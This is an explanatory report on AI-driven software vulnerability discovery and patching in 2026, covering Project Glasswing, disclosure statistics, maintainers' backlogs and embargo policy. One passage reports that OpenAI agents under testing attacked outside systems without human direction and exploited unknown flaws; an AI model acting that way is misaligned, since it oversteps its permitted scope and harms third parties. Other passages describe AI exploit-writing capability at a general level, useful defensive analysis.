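Few figures exist on AI security patches, but they are encouraging. By October 2025 Google's CodeMender agent had contributed 72 fixes to open-source projects. Maintainers have merged 69% of the patches from Patch the Planet, a programme run by the security firm Trail of Bits. OpenAI's Defense Factory, which repairs software for selected partners, had to withdraw only 0.53% of its fixes. Lbath and colleagues, who collected these figures, found that repair was the least measured of the abilities they studied.

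A merged patch may still be wrong. Owners usually withdraw a fix because it breaks something, and they may never notice one that leaves part of the flaw in place. Studies of AI-written changes meant to make programs faster, rather than to fix security flaws, suggest that some get little review. *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) reports that projects merged 57% of such changes written by AI agents and 65% of those written by people. The median time to merge was less than two minutes for the AI changes and more than two and a half hours for the human ones. One reason may be that the person running the agent often approves its work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) notes that these approvals usually take minutes and leave no record of a review.

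That study also found that small projects accepted 64% of agents' fixes, while large ones accepted 44%. When the researchers tested rejected fixes, most of the claimed improvements failed, so maintainers had good reason to be selective. *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests* (2026) found that projects merged 73.5% of the AI changes it examined, which reorganise code. Some of the merged changes set off new warnings from a security scanner, with no visible discussion of security. None of these studies covers security patches, which may get closer attention.

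Automatic checking could reduce the number of bad patches that reach maintainers. Lbath and colleagues tested an AI judge on real security fixes and found that it agreed with a careful human reviewer 85% of the time. Suppose that 69% of AI patches are correct and that the judge is right about 85% of both good and bad patches. Then 93% of the patches it approves would be correct, and the remaining 7% would match the share of incomplete fixes in the older study mentioned earlier. The judge would also reject 15% of the good patches.

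AI patches add more repair capacity when they leave less work for people. Suppose the team that fixes 10 flaws a week spends four hours on each: one to confirm the report, one and a half to write the patch, one to review it and half an hour to release it. If AI writes the patches and the team accepts 69% of them, it has to review about 1.45 patches per fix. Each fix then takes just under three hours, so the team can fix between 13 and 14 flaws a week. That is enough if 12 flaws arrive each week, but not if 16 do. If AI also confirmed the reports and checked the patches so reliably that each fix took one hour of human work, the team could fix 40 a week.

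Operators would still have to install all these fixes, so much of the backlog could move from the maintainers' queue to theirs.

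## Who searches for flaws at scale, and how long their lead lasts

The argument that AI favours defenders depends on software owners searching their code before attackers do. In 2026 AI developers tried to make this happen by giving their strongest models to selected defenders first. The best-known attempt was Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

### Who received Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists twelve partners for the project's launch on 7 April 2026: Anthropic itself, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Broadcom, Cisco, NVIDIA, the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation. Many of them had already been using the model for several weeks before the launch. Anthropic also gave the model to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them.

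Participants received the model for defensive work, such as searching their own code and open-source code for flaws. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in usage credits, after which they would pay $25 for every million tokens the model reads and $125 for every million it writes. Anthropic also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Cheng and colleagues explain that a main reason for restricting access was the model's ability to write exploits and combine them into complete attacks.

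Independent researchers who earn rewards by finding flaws in other companies' software got no access. Neither did companies controlled from China or Russia, which Anthropic's terms exclude from all its models. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, compares this exclusion to an export control, except that a private company set it.

On 2 June Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the new group covered industries poorly represented in the first, including power, water, healthcare and hardware. That brought the total to about 200, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools. In October it moved the project's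 members into a broader programme, which has three levels of access and takes applications from security professionals.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI, like Anthropic, requires organisations to register before using its best models for exploiting flaws. In June, OpenAI made its restricted model GPT-5.5-Cyber more capable and less likely to refuse security work, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The same article adds that researchers can already find many of the same bugs without models like Mythos.

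The launch partners had a real but limited lead over users of public models. Mosk cites a test on 898 real vulnerabilities in which Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for 157 and GPT-5.5 for 120. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public two weeks after Glasswing began. But the public versions of such models restrict dangerous uses, so an ordinary user might not have got the same results.

### Measuring what early access did

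Mosk used the exclusion of Chinese firms to estimate the effect of access. The method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in the group with access to the change in the excluded group over the same period. If both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate, the extra growth in the group with access is the effect of that access.

Mosk counted the vulnerabilities published each month from October 2025 to September 2026 in the products of 13 Glasswing firms (the launch partners and IBM, which joined in May) and 267 Chinese firms. The equation is

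log(1 + N) = firm effect + month effect + β × access + error

N is the number of vulnerabilities published for a firm in a month. The firm effect accounts for lasting differences between firms, such as Microsoft's size, and the month effect accounts for changes that affected all firms. Access is 1 for a Glasswing firm once it has the model and 0 otherwise, so β measures the extra growth in N that comes with access.

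Mosk's estimate of β is 0.784. Since e^0.784 is about 2.2, disclosures at Glasswing firms more than doubled relative to Chinese firms, an increase of about 36 per firm each month. The raw totals suggest a larger effect. Disclosures at the average Glasswing firm rose fourfold, from 29 to 116 a month, while the Chinese total rose by a factor of 1.2, from 157 to 193, which makes the relative increase 3.2-fold. The main estimate is lower because it weights every firm equally, whereas Microsoft and Google dominate the totals.

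A second comparison group consists of 26 large non-Chinese firms, such as Oracle, Adobe and Intel. Some of them may have gained access in the June expansion, so Mosk ends that comparison in May.

| Comparison | Estimated change in Glasswing firms' disclosures |
|---|---|
| Chinese firms | +119% |
| Chinese and Russian firms | +119% |
| Chinese firms, allowing for Glasswing firms' earlier growth | +99% |
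| Chinese firms, with a separate effect for Claude Opus 4.6 | +63% |
| Large non-Chinese firms, up to May 2026 | +40% |
| Chinese firms, with an imaginary launch a year earlier | −3% |

The last row is a check on the method. Nothing happened in April 2025, and the method correctly finds almost no effect.

The 40% figure covers only the first two months of access, so it is not as weak beside the first row as it looks. The gap between Glasswing and Chinese firms was also smaller then, since most of it opened after June.

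A more serious qualification is that some of the apparent benefit of restricted access may have come from Opus 4.6, a model that most of the world could use. Anthropic released it to the public in February 2026, but Chinese firms could not use it either. When Mosk estimates a separate effect from February, disclosures at Glasswing firms rise by about 57% from that month and by a further 63% after Glasswing launched. The split is rough because launch partners already had Mythos Preview in March.

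The Chinese firms are also an imperfect comparison. Five of them account for about two thirds of the group's vulnerabilities, and the two largest contributors, Tenda and TOTOLINK, make routers. VulDB, an independent database, issues 44% of the CVE records for Chinese products. It issued 172 in April but only 85, 34 and 18 in the next three months, a decline that would widen the gap for reasons unrelated to AI. Adding Russian firms hardly tests the result, since the nine in the sample contributed only 10 vulnerabilities. Mosk looked for signs that China had tightened its disclosure rules after the launch and found none.

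Disclosures of high-impact flaws rose the most, to about two and a half times their earlier level relative to Chinese firms, so the extra disclosures were not mostly trivial. Flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as a missing permission check, rose about as much as those that a crash reveals. The median time between reserving a CVE identifier and publishing the record fell from 75 days to 22, so the firms were not simply publishing old reports.

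### Who found the extra flaws

Before it had access to the model, the average Glasswing firm published about 4 flaws a month that its own staff had found, compared with 32 a month afterwards. This is the study's best evidence that the model helped owners search their own code.

Reports from outsiders also tripled, from 18 a month per firm to 54. Outsiders account for about 42% of the rise and internal teams for 32%, while the source of the rest is unknown. Some outside reports may have come from organisations using Mythos Preview on other companies' code. But reports by individuals with no stated employer also tripled, from 11 to 33, and few of those people can have had access to the model. Mosk's estimate therefore includes a good deal of searching that Glasswing did not directly make possible.

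Most of the outside increase came from people who had no credited finds in 2024. Mosk followed 7,237 researchers who did have credited finds that year and compared those who had worked on Glasswing firms' code with those who had not. Those who had worked only on Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws in it after the launch and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese vendors. They were as likely as before to report at least one flaw in a given month.

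This suggests that giving a model to large firms can help firms without it, because skilled people go where they face less competition. The numbers are small, though. For the 981 researchers who had mostly studied Glasswing firms' code, the fall is about one flaw every two years. Their reports on that code had already started to decline during 2025, so Glasswing may not have caused all of the fall.

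Finding more flaws did not noticeably slow fixing. Mosk looked at flaws that the Zero Day Initiative had reported to vendors and found that, relative to other firms, Glasswing firms fixed them at least as quickly as before. The estimate rules out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions still took a median of one day to pass other projects' fixes on to users. However, both measures leave out flaws not yet fixed and disclosed, and Anthropic reported in May that partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, most of them still undisclosed.

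### Whether attackers used the extra disclosures

If published fixes mainly help attackers, attacks should increase when disclosures double. Mosk tested this using CISA's and VulnCheck's lists of known exploited vulnerabilities.

Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing firms' vulnerabilities within a month of publication. After the launch, that share fell by 0.9 percentage points relative to Chinese firms. Most of the fall came from zero-days, here meaning flaws that attackers had exploited by the day of publication.

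The share of published vulnerabilities that attackers exploit can fall even when the number of attacks does not. From January 2024 to March 2026, the Glasswing firms together published about 342 vulnerabilities a month, and attackers exploited about 6.5 of them, or 1.9%, within three months. If the monthly total rose by two thirds to 570 and attackers still exploited 6.5, the share would fall to 1.1%. Mosk found roughly this pattern, with a falling share but no measurable change in the number of exploited vulnerabilities.

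Firms often learn of a zero-day by detecting an attack, whereas a flaw that a model finds by reading code usually has no attack connected with it. Adding many such flaws would therefore also lower the share of zero-days, even if defenders found none of them before attackers did. If defenders were finding flaws before attackers, the number of zero-days should eventually fall, but it stayed at about four a month. Mosk expects any such fall to take time, because most of the zero-days that attackers used in mid-2026 were developed before the launch.

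Mosk concludes that the counts rule out a doubling of attacks on Glasswing firms but not a moderate change. This is true for attacks within two or three months of publication, but not for n-day attacks alone, which matter most to the argument about published fixes. For those, the margin of error runs from a fall of almost 80% to nearly a tripling. The counts also cover only flaws published up to May, which leaves out the much larger number published over the summer.

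The comparison with Chinese firms has a different weakness. The first evidence of an attack typically appears 175 days after publication for Chinese products, but on the day of publication for Glasswing firms' products. Only eight vulnerabilities in the Chinese group were exploited within three months, so a few cases could change the result. Mosk calls the decline in the share suggestive rather than established.

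Published exploit code kept up with disclosures, rising by about two thirds relative to the large non-Chinese firms. Attackers had more ready-made code but apparently left most of it unused. They may have too few people to exploit every flaw they could, and if so, AI agents could remove that limit.

Anthropic chose the study's 13 firms, which are among the world's largest software producers and unlike most defenders. Mosk counts disclosures, so the study doesn't measure how many flaws remain or when users installed the fixes. The results support the claim that well-resourced owners can find and fix flaws at scale before attackers respond, but they don't show that the software people run became safer.

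### How long before anyone can download a similar model

Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. China's Z.ai took less time. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it announced GLM 5.3 on 14 August, about four months after Glasswing began, and said it would hold back the weights (the model's parameters) for two weeks while selected security partners used the model. Z.ai argued that open-source developers and small security teams should also have advanced defensive tools, the journalists Baptista and Chen report.

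Anthropic compared GLM 5.3 and Mythos Preview on flaws in browser engines. Lbath and colleagues report that GLM 5.3 built complete exploits in 12% of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 14%. The difference of about eight exploits could be due to chance.

Other measurements give longer delays. Lbath and colleagues found that open-weight models typically match closed models' scores on twelve security benchmarks about eight months later, with estimates from 5.4 to 10 months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the delay at six to seven months.

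In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM 5.2, the June predecessor of GLM 5.3. On short tasks it matched closed models released four months earlier, and on long simulated attacks it matched those released nearly seven months earlier. The gap between open-weight and closed models had been six to ten months in 2025. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, also judged GLM 5.2 similar to a closed model released four months earlier.

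AISI cautioned in July that its results did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat Mythos Preview's recent jump. GLM 5.3 repeated it within weeks, at least in writing browser exploits. This makes the shorter estimates more relevant to exploitation, though one model's performance on one kind of flaw does not establish a trend.

The delay for finding flaws is harder to establish. Lbath and colleagues dated when each kind of model first found real flaws without help. Open-weight models trailed the first AI system of any kind by about 10 months, and by about 14 months in matching an expert's accuracy. These delays are upper limits, because people may have used the models successfully before anyone documented it. By October 2026, one system built on the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro had reported flaws in a large codebase, and 94.5% of its reports were correct, though nobody knows how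 many flaws it missed.

Price does not hold attackers back much either. In AISI's tests, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM 5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### How much protection the lead provides

A head start protects users only if owners can find flaws, fix them and distribute the fixes before it ends. GLM 5.3's weights were due around 28 August, 143 days after the launch of Glasswing and 87 days after its expansion. For a flaw that a partner finds on its first day of access, the table shows how many machines would still lack the fix on 28 August.

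It uses repair times of 22 days, the Glasswing firms' median time from reserving an identifier to publication, and 96 days, the low end of the Zero Day Initiative's yearly medians. After that, half of the machines still unpatched install the fix every 27 days with silent updates, or every 41 days with manual ones.

| Access begins | Days to fix | Days left to install it | Machines without the fix, silent updates | Machines without the fix, manual updates |
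|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 22 | 121 | 4% | 13% |
| 7 April | 96 | 47 | 30% | 45% |
| 2 June | 22 | 65 | 19% | 33% |
| 2 June | 96 | None | 100% | 100% |

A launch partner that fixed its own code quickly could protect nearly all its users in time. An organisation that joined in June and depended on a slow supplier might have had no fix before attackers could download a comparable model. The table favours defenders by assuming that they find every flaw on the first day, and 22 days is probably too low an estimate of the time from discovery to fix. But attackers also need time to search, and partners who had the model in March would have had a longer lead.

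Partners have since received newer models, so they still have an advantage in finding the hardest flaws. But that advantage doesn't protect users from unfixed flaws that an older model could find. Each time an open-weight model catches up with an older model, the risk to users depends on how many of those easier flaws are still on their machines.

Z.ai's two-week delay added little time for repairs. Baptista and Chen report that the company also trained GLM 5.3 to reject malicious requests and added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, but that critics say these safeguards are harder to enforce on downloaded copies.

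### Thousands of new finders

Public records show many more people finding flaws. CVE records credited 10,326 different finders from January to October 2026, up from 3,987 in the same months of 2025, according to Lbath and colleagues. People and teams with no earlier credits earned 70% of the credits, compared with 51% in 2025. Their share had fallen every year from 2022 to 2025.

Lbath and colleagues take this as a sign that finding flaws no longer requires a track record. The timing and the rise in newcomers' reports to Glasswing firms are both consistent with the spread of capable public models. But only 43% of the 2026 records name any finder, and fewer than 3% name an AI system, so it is unclear from the records how many newcomers relied on AI.

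Everyone counted in these figures found a flaw that ended up in the public record, which helps defenders if maintainers can handle the reports. The figures also show that many people with little experience can now do work that used to take specialists. There is no equivalent list of people who find a flaw and keep it secret.

### Attackers who search for themselves

The evidence that attackers use AI to obtain zero-days consists of a few cases. In May 2026 Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported a zero-day exploit that criminals had built with AI. Lbath and colleagues cite the report among several incidents that confirm attackers' use of AI agents. They also cite a campaign that Gambit Security described in September, in which agents broke into hundreds of online retailers for about $25 each. Cheap attacks on many small targets don't necessarily require new flaws, so that campaign is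 better evidence that attacks are getting cheaper than that attackers are using AI to find new flaws.

The clearest demonstration that AI can carry out the whole process came in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing attacked outside systems without human direction. Over days to weeks, they found and exploited previously unknown flaws in those systems. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and was one of the targets, and the AI evaluator METR both confirmed this. Attackers with a similar model and enough computing power could presumably do the same on purpose.

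Attackers tried to exploit the PHP flaw mentioned earlier while it was still secret. They may have found it themselves, as three other parties had, or learned of it from a leak.

Lbath and colleagues found no source that attributes a measurable share of intrusions to AI agents. The share of exploited flaws that attackers use by the day of disclosure has not risen either, according to VulnCheck's figures. Neither observation is very reassuring yet, because secret attacks take a long time to discover. In Bilge and Dumitras's older sample, the median zero-day attack ran for eight months before disclosure. If that still holds, half of the zero-day attacks that began when GLM 5.3's weights came out would remain hidden until at least late April 2027.

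### Flaws that reach a government first

A government may not need to search for flaws itself if the law requires others to report what they find. Mosk explains that since September 2021, China has required vendors to report vulnerabilities in their products to its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days. Researchers may not publish details before a fix is available, and nobody may share them with foreign organisations other than the vendor.

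Unlike ordinary coordinated disclosure, these rules let a government learn of each flaw almost immediately. If the fix takes 96 days, the ministry knows about the flaw for nearly all of that time, while every user is still vulnerable. A state that wanted to attack those users would have a head start much like the one Glasswing gave defenders. Mosk describes the rules but gives no evidence that China uses the reports this way.

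AI is likely to increase the number of flaws reported to the ministry. A Chinese vendor that uses a model to find a flaw in its own routers or phones has to report it, even though the vendor's purpose is defensive. People in many countries use these products, so the reports could help attacks abroad as well as protect users in China.

Outsiders cannot tell how many flaws the ministry holds. The number of vulnerabilities that appear only in China's national database fell from about 33 a month in 2024 to 8 a month after April 2026, but the authorities choose what to publish there, and Mosk notes that no public data could reveal flaws they have withheld altogether.

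## Whether reported flaws get fixed

Project Glasswing's best-documented members are large companies that repair their own code, and they kept up with the extra findings. In November 2026, Lbath and colleagues at NIST, the US standards agency, and at universities in Grenoble and Maryland published a survey covering a wider range of software. For the first half, AI agents searched more than 50,000 sources for evidence of what AI systems can do, and two of the researchers checked the resulting ratings. For the second half, the team collected 503 statements about the expected effects of using AI to find flaws and compared them with public records, including 304,028 CVE records published since 2018, Chrome's bug tracker, and the results of programmes that report flaws to maintainers.

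### More flaws, fixed at the same speed

From January to October 2026, software owners and others published 89,749 CVE records, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The monthly total nearly quadrupled, from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. GitHub, VulnCheck, Oracle, the Linux kernel, Chrome and Microsoft accounted for two thirds of the yearly increase. The share of records rated critical or high severity rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% between July and October 2026. Lbath and colleagues also found a rise when they compared only the same publishers and the same types of flaw.

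A CVE record normally appears with a fix, so maintainers must have fixed far more flaws than in 2025. The maintainers who fixed them don't seem to have slowed down. At the Zero Day Initiative, the median time from report to release stayed within its usual range of 96 to 119 days until the most recent quarter, when it was 148 days. That is longer than the programme's 120-day deadline, but the figure covers only six weeks and 28 fixed flaws.

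Chrome's developers became slightly faster at fixing outsiders' reports, taking a median of 50 days from 2020 to 2023, 44 days in 2025 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. Reports that named an AI system as the finder took 16 to 26 days. Lbath and colleagues don't explain the difference. Such reports may more often include a working test, or some may come from Google's own AI teams, who can easily reach Chrome's developers.

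These medians include only flaws that somebody fixed. Suppose a vendor receives 100 reports in one year and fixes 80 of them, each in about 100 days. The next year it receives 400 and again fixes 80 in about 100 days. The median doesn't change, but the share of reports fixed falls from 80% to 20%. Judging whether discovery leads to repair therefore also requires knowing how many reports remain unfixed.

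### Reports sent in bulk

Lbath and colleagues collected that figure for nine sets of reports. Two of the sets come from Anthropic, which has an outside firm review some findings before it reports them and sends others directly.

| Finder | Reports | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| **Built into the project's own routine** | | |
| OSS-Fuzz, within 90 days | 23,907 | 71% |
| **Selected reports to outside maintainers** | | |
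| Project Zero, Google's team of human researchers | 376 | 93% |
| Big Sleep, Google's AI agent | 87 | 94% |
| FuzzingBrain, an AI system | 62 | 58% |
| **Bulk reports to outside maintainers** | | |
| syzbot, a fuzzer for the Linux kernel, within 90 days | 8,387 | 26% |
| Patch the Planet | 2,118 | 24% |
| Anthropic, reviewed by a firm | 1,871 | 25% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | 3,216 | 5% |
| XBOW, an AI agent that hunts for bug rewards | 1,060 | 12% |

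Outside maintainers fixed 58% to 94% of selected reports but only 5% to 26% of those sent in bulk. AI did not create this gap, since syzbot's figures are from 2019 to 2023 and involve no language models. Large numbers of reports don't always lead to neglect. OSS-Fuzz sent more reports than all the other sources combined, and projects fixed 71% of them within three months.

The groups are not strictly comparable. They cover different software, and their reports differ in severity and in how many are correct. They also count fixes over different periods. OSS-Fuzz and syzbot count fixes made within 90 days, whereas the others count all fixes up to a certain date, when some reports were years old and others had only just arrived. Under the second method, a programme that is growing quickly will look worse than one that has stopped, because more of its reports are recent.

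Patch the Planet's success rate also depends heavily on the measure used. Maintainers merged 69% of its patches but have fixed only 24% of the flaws it reported. Many of its reports presumably had no patch or are still unanswered.

Maintainers fixed 25% of the Anthropic reports that a firm had reviewed and 5% of the others. This is the most informative comparison because Anthropic found both groups of flaws with the same family of models. Review probably helped, but Anthropic prioritises critical and high-severity flaws when it sends findings for review, and maintainers would fix those first anyway.

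### What happened to Anthropic's findings

Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard that tracks its findings in open-source software from discovery to repair. The dashboard starts with candidates, which Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines as every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability before anyone has checked it. Six outside firms reproduce some candidates, judge their severity and write reports. Anthropic sends others to maintainers unchecked, sometimes because the maintainers ask for them.

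Coopersmith (2026) copied the dashboard's first totals to a security mailing list in May, so they can be compared with later ones. The May figures for candidates and for the two kinds of report come from the security firm VulnCheck.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported after a firm's review | 467 | 1,862 |
| Reported directly | 1,129 | 3,225 |
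| All reports | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Fixed | 97 | 629 |

Between the two dates, the total number of reports grew by about 149 a week and the total number of fixes by about 23. The number of reported but unfixed findings therefore roughly tripled, from about 1,500 to about 4,460. The average project had received between seven and eight reports from Anthropic and fixed about one.

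Many of the reports were recent, so a low share of fixes is partly to be expected. But even if all 629 fixes were for reports sent by 22 May, maintainers would have fixed only about 39% of those reports after more than five months. This upper limit could be slightly higher, because Anthropic later removed duplicates from its totals. Age also doesn't explain the difference between reviewed and direct reports. The direct reports had probably had more time to be fixed, since about a third of them dated from before 22 May, compared with a quarter of the reviewed ones.

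Findings also pile up before anyone reports them to maintainers. The firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates by November and confirmed 6,009, or 94%, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 findings through this route. Some of the rest are duplicates or bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Others are real flaws that Anthropic and the firms have not had the capacity to report.

Publication of the flaws is further behind. By November, Anthropic's findings had received 230 CVE records and 503 advisories on GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code. Some findings had both. Some maintainers fix flaws without publishing an advisory, so these numbers don't measure how many flaws have been fixed.

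Anthropic's dashboard includes a ledger with a cryptographic fingerprint of each finding, which lets outsiders check later that Anthropic has not altered the details. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, the dashboard's most detailed critic, complained in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that three weeks after launch the ledger still showed only 27 fixed flaws, although Anthropic had announced 88 advisories. Ten hidden findings had passed the company's 90-day limit, and another 168 would pass it within a month. The disclosure policy was also unclear. In one passage, Anthropic promised details after 90 days or once a patch was out, whichever came first. In another, it said it would generally wait 45 days after a patch before publishing full technical details.

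In July, Garrity (2026) wrote in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* that the ledger had not grown beyond its original 1,611 entries and that more than 150 findings were overdue. He had traced only 126 CVE records to Anthropic's findings and thought the claims made for AI discovery went well beyond the evidence.

Anthropic has since answered part of this criticism. By November the ledger had 7,349 entries, and the dashboard described many of the published flaws. Garrity's concern about the backlog remains. In June he estimated that Anthropic would need about 2.4 years to work through its candidates at its reporting rate then. Reporting has since slowed from roughly 186 a week to about 149, and by November Anthropic had found almost 15,000 more candidates but added only about 3,500 reports.

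### The view from curl

Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data transfer library curl, has written blog posts and weekly emails about the workload of the security team that receives its flaw reports. The team has six members, all unpaid in that role, he writes in *curl 8.23.0*.

At first the problem was bad reports. Lbath and colleagues say the curl team confirmed about 5% of the reports it received in 2025. In one week that December, the team received six reports. Two were obviously "AI slop", meaning worthless text from a language model, and one described a real problem. Stenberg (2025) wrote in *Daniel's week* that checking possible security problems had taken many hours. But people using AI tools had also found all three of the vulnerabilities that curl was then preparing to announce.

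The curl project stopped paying rewards for security reports at the end of January 2026. It also stopped receiving reports through the platform HackerOne, but soon decided that leaving had been a mistake. In *curl security moves again*, Stenberg (2026) announced that the project would return to HackerOne from 1 March, still without rewards. Stenberg had noticed fewer reports in February but couldn't tell whether this was because the rewards had ended or because the platform had changed.

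Ending the rewards may have reduced the number of reports, but only briefly. Stenberg estimated that by April curl was receiving reports at slightly more than twice the 2025 rate, and their quality was high. A week later the average was one every 20 hours. "Now we instead suffer under a massive load of good reports," Stenberg wrote. A good report can take more work than a bad one, because the team has to fix the problem, find out which versions it affects and write an advisory.

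In June, Stenberg apologised to curl's contributors because security reports had kept him from reviewing their changes. A week later, the project had 18 vulnerabilities waiting for the next release. Stenberg said that a security engineer from Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, had just spent a week on the code and listed 22 more issues, and that the team had so far confirmed one of them as a vulnerability.

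The curl team could still act quickly on a serious flaw. On 15 September, Anthropic reported one that could let a malicious server run its own code on the computer of someone uploading a file. The maintainers confirmed it within hours and shortened the release cycle from eight weeks to six. A week before the release, Stenberg (2026) told users in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that a serious fix was coming but gave no details. The fix came out on 14 October, 29 days after the report, in a version that repaired 24 vulnerabilities.

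Curl also stopped accepting vulnerability reports for the month of July to cope with the load. Stenberg called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while, because the maintainers rested and caught up on other work. No customers complained and no emergency arose. But he admitted that nobody yet knew whether attackers had benefited, and anyone who found a flaw that month had to wait to report it.

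In November, 45 reports arrived in a single email from Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source projects whose maintainers sign up for it. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, describes the result:

| The team's verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the 45 reports, 41 (91%) described a real problem, but only 11% described a vulnerability. Many of the proposed patches needed further work, and eleven of the bugs were still unfixed when Stenberg wrote about them. The incorrect report recommended a change that would have created the vulnerability it described.

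These verdicts make the low fix rates in bulk programmes look less alarming, because an unfixed report may describe an ordinary bug that can wait. If other maintainers judged Anthropic's 3,225 direct reports as strictly as curl did, only about 360 would count as vulnerabilities. That estimate may be too low, because curl is unusually well audited and had recently raised its standard for what counts as a vulnerability. Maintainers of wolfSSL, an encryption library, confirmed 97% of reports, according to Lbath and colleagues.

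### Other maintainers

Smaller projects have less practice with security reports. Rclone, a program for copying files to and from cloud storage, received about 20 in its first ten years and more than 40 in a single month in 2026. Its maintainer, Nick Craig-Wood, says about 75% contained something worth looking at (quoted in Willison, 2026). Handling the reports took a huge amount of time, even with AI tools to sort them and draft fixes.

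Rclone also had to wait for GitHub, which assigns the project's CVE identifiers. This used to take two or three days and now takes three to four weeks, so Craig-Wood releases fixes with "CVE-PENDING" in place of the identifier. Users get the fix without delay, but security tools that search for known flaws by identifier may not recognise the flaw for weeks.

Linux kernel maintainers were getting more bug reports than they could handle long before language models, as syzbot's figures show. Their main response to AI has been to change their secrecy rules by asking people to treat any bug found with a language model as already public. This makes sense if others with a similar model are likely to find the same bug, because secrecy would then mostly hide it from people who could help fix it.

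### How long to keep a flaw secret

The agreed period of secrecy in coordinated disclosure is called an embargo. A longer embargo gives maintainers more time to write a fix, but also gives other people more time to find the flaw. If the chance of rediscovery in a year is r, the chance that somebody else finds the flaw during an embargo of D days is

P = 1 − (1 − r)^(D/365)

The table uses RAND's older estimate of 5.7% a year and two higher rates chosen for illustration.

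| Length of embargo | r = 5.7% | r = 50% | r = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.1% | 1% | 4% |
| 45 days | 0.7% | 8% | 25% |
| 90 days | 1.4% | 16% | 43% |
| 120 days | 1.9% | 20% | 53% |

At the old rediscovery rate, extending an embargo from 45 to 90 days added less than one percentage point to the risk that someone else would find the flaw, but at 90% a year it adds 18 points. Rediscovery is dangerous mainly when the finder doesn't report the flaw, and most finders may report it.

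Nobody has measured the current rate, although there are signs that it has risen. Garrity found several entries in Anthropic's ledger where the fix was older than the report. In another case, the security company AISLE had found and fixed a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL well before Anthropic reported it. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its own totals, mainly because many of its reported findings duplicated each other. These duplicates show only that repeated searches with similar models find the same flaws, but attackers can use similar models too. In the PHP case described earlier, attackers tried to exploit the flaw before the embargo ended.

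Shorter embargoes would leave many maintainers without a fix. The Zero Day Initiative's median is already longer than the common 90-day limit, and well over half the reports Anthropic sent by May were still unfixed in November. If Anthropic had published all its overdue findings in July, as Garrity wanted, it would have kept its promise but given attackers the details of any flaws that maintainers had not yet fixed.

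### A rumour of a flaw

Even a short embargo assumes that the flaw stays secret while maintainers discuss it. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist and core maintainer of the OCaml programming language's compiler, challenged this assumption in August 2026. Someone had publicly shared a fix for an OCaml project for review. Review normally takes a few days, and Madhavapeddy considered a release within a week or two reasonable. Willison relates that within about ten minutes of the fix being shared, Madhavapeddy's website began receiving requests that tested for this kind of flaw.

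Madhavapeddy took this as a sign that automated systems watch public code for fixes. The timing alone is weak evidence, because websites constantly receive automated requests that test for common flaws. The experiment mentioned earlier, in which his AI agents found the flaw from only a rough idea of it, is stronger evidence. Claude Fable refused the task, so he used the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro.

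This example involves only one flaw, and Madhavapeddy knows OCaml far better than most attackers do. But a hint makes the search much easier for anyone by revealing that a flaw exists and roughly where to look. Hints are also hard to avoid. A maintainer may ask a colleague for help in a chat group, or announce that an urgent release is coming, as curl did in October.

### Proposed changes

A reader's comment on Schneier's post about this case summarises three of Madhavapeddy's proposals, which are to develop fixes in private (as Ament and colleagues also recommend), to release them continuously instead of saving them for a scheduled version, and to use virtual patching. In virtual patching, a company that carries a website's traffic blocks requests that could exploit the flaw until the site's owner installs the fix. This can protect many sites at once, but not software that runs on a user's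 own computer, such as a compiler or an image viewer. Madhavapeddy also asked Project Glasswing to give OCaml's maintainers access to its models.

Since 26 October 2026, curl has asked people to report flaws of low and medium severity in public, and it keeps only high and critical ones secret. More than 90% of the reports it received in recent years fell below high severity. In *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg invites anyone to challenge the team's ratings and help with advisories. One reason for the change is that whenever curl announces vulnerabilities, many researchers use AI to look for similar mistakes or gaps in the fixes. Public reports could let them do this before the release, while the team can still correct the fix.

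Stenberg acknowledges that the policy gives attackers slightly longer to exploit these flaws, and sees no way to avoid this. The fix may be public for weeks before the release that contains it. The policy also depends on correct severity ratings. Stenberg says finders almost never underrate a flaw, but two medium-severity flaws can sometimes do serious damage together.

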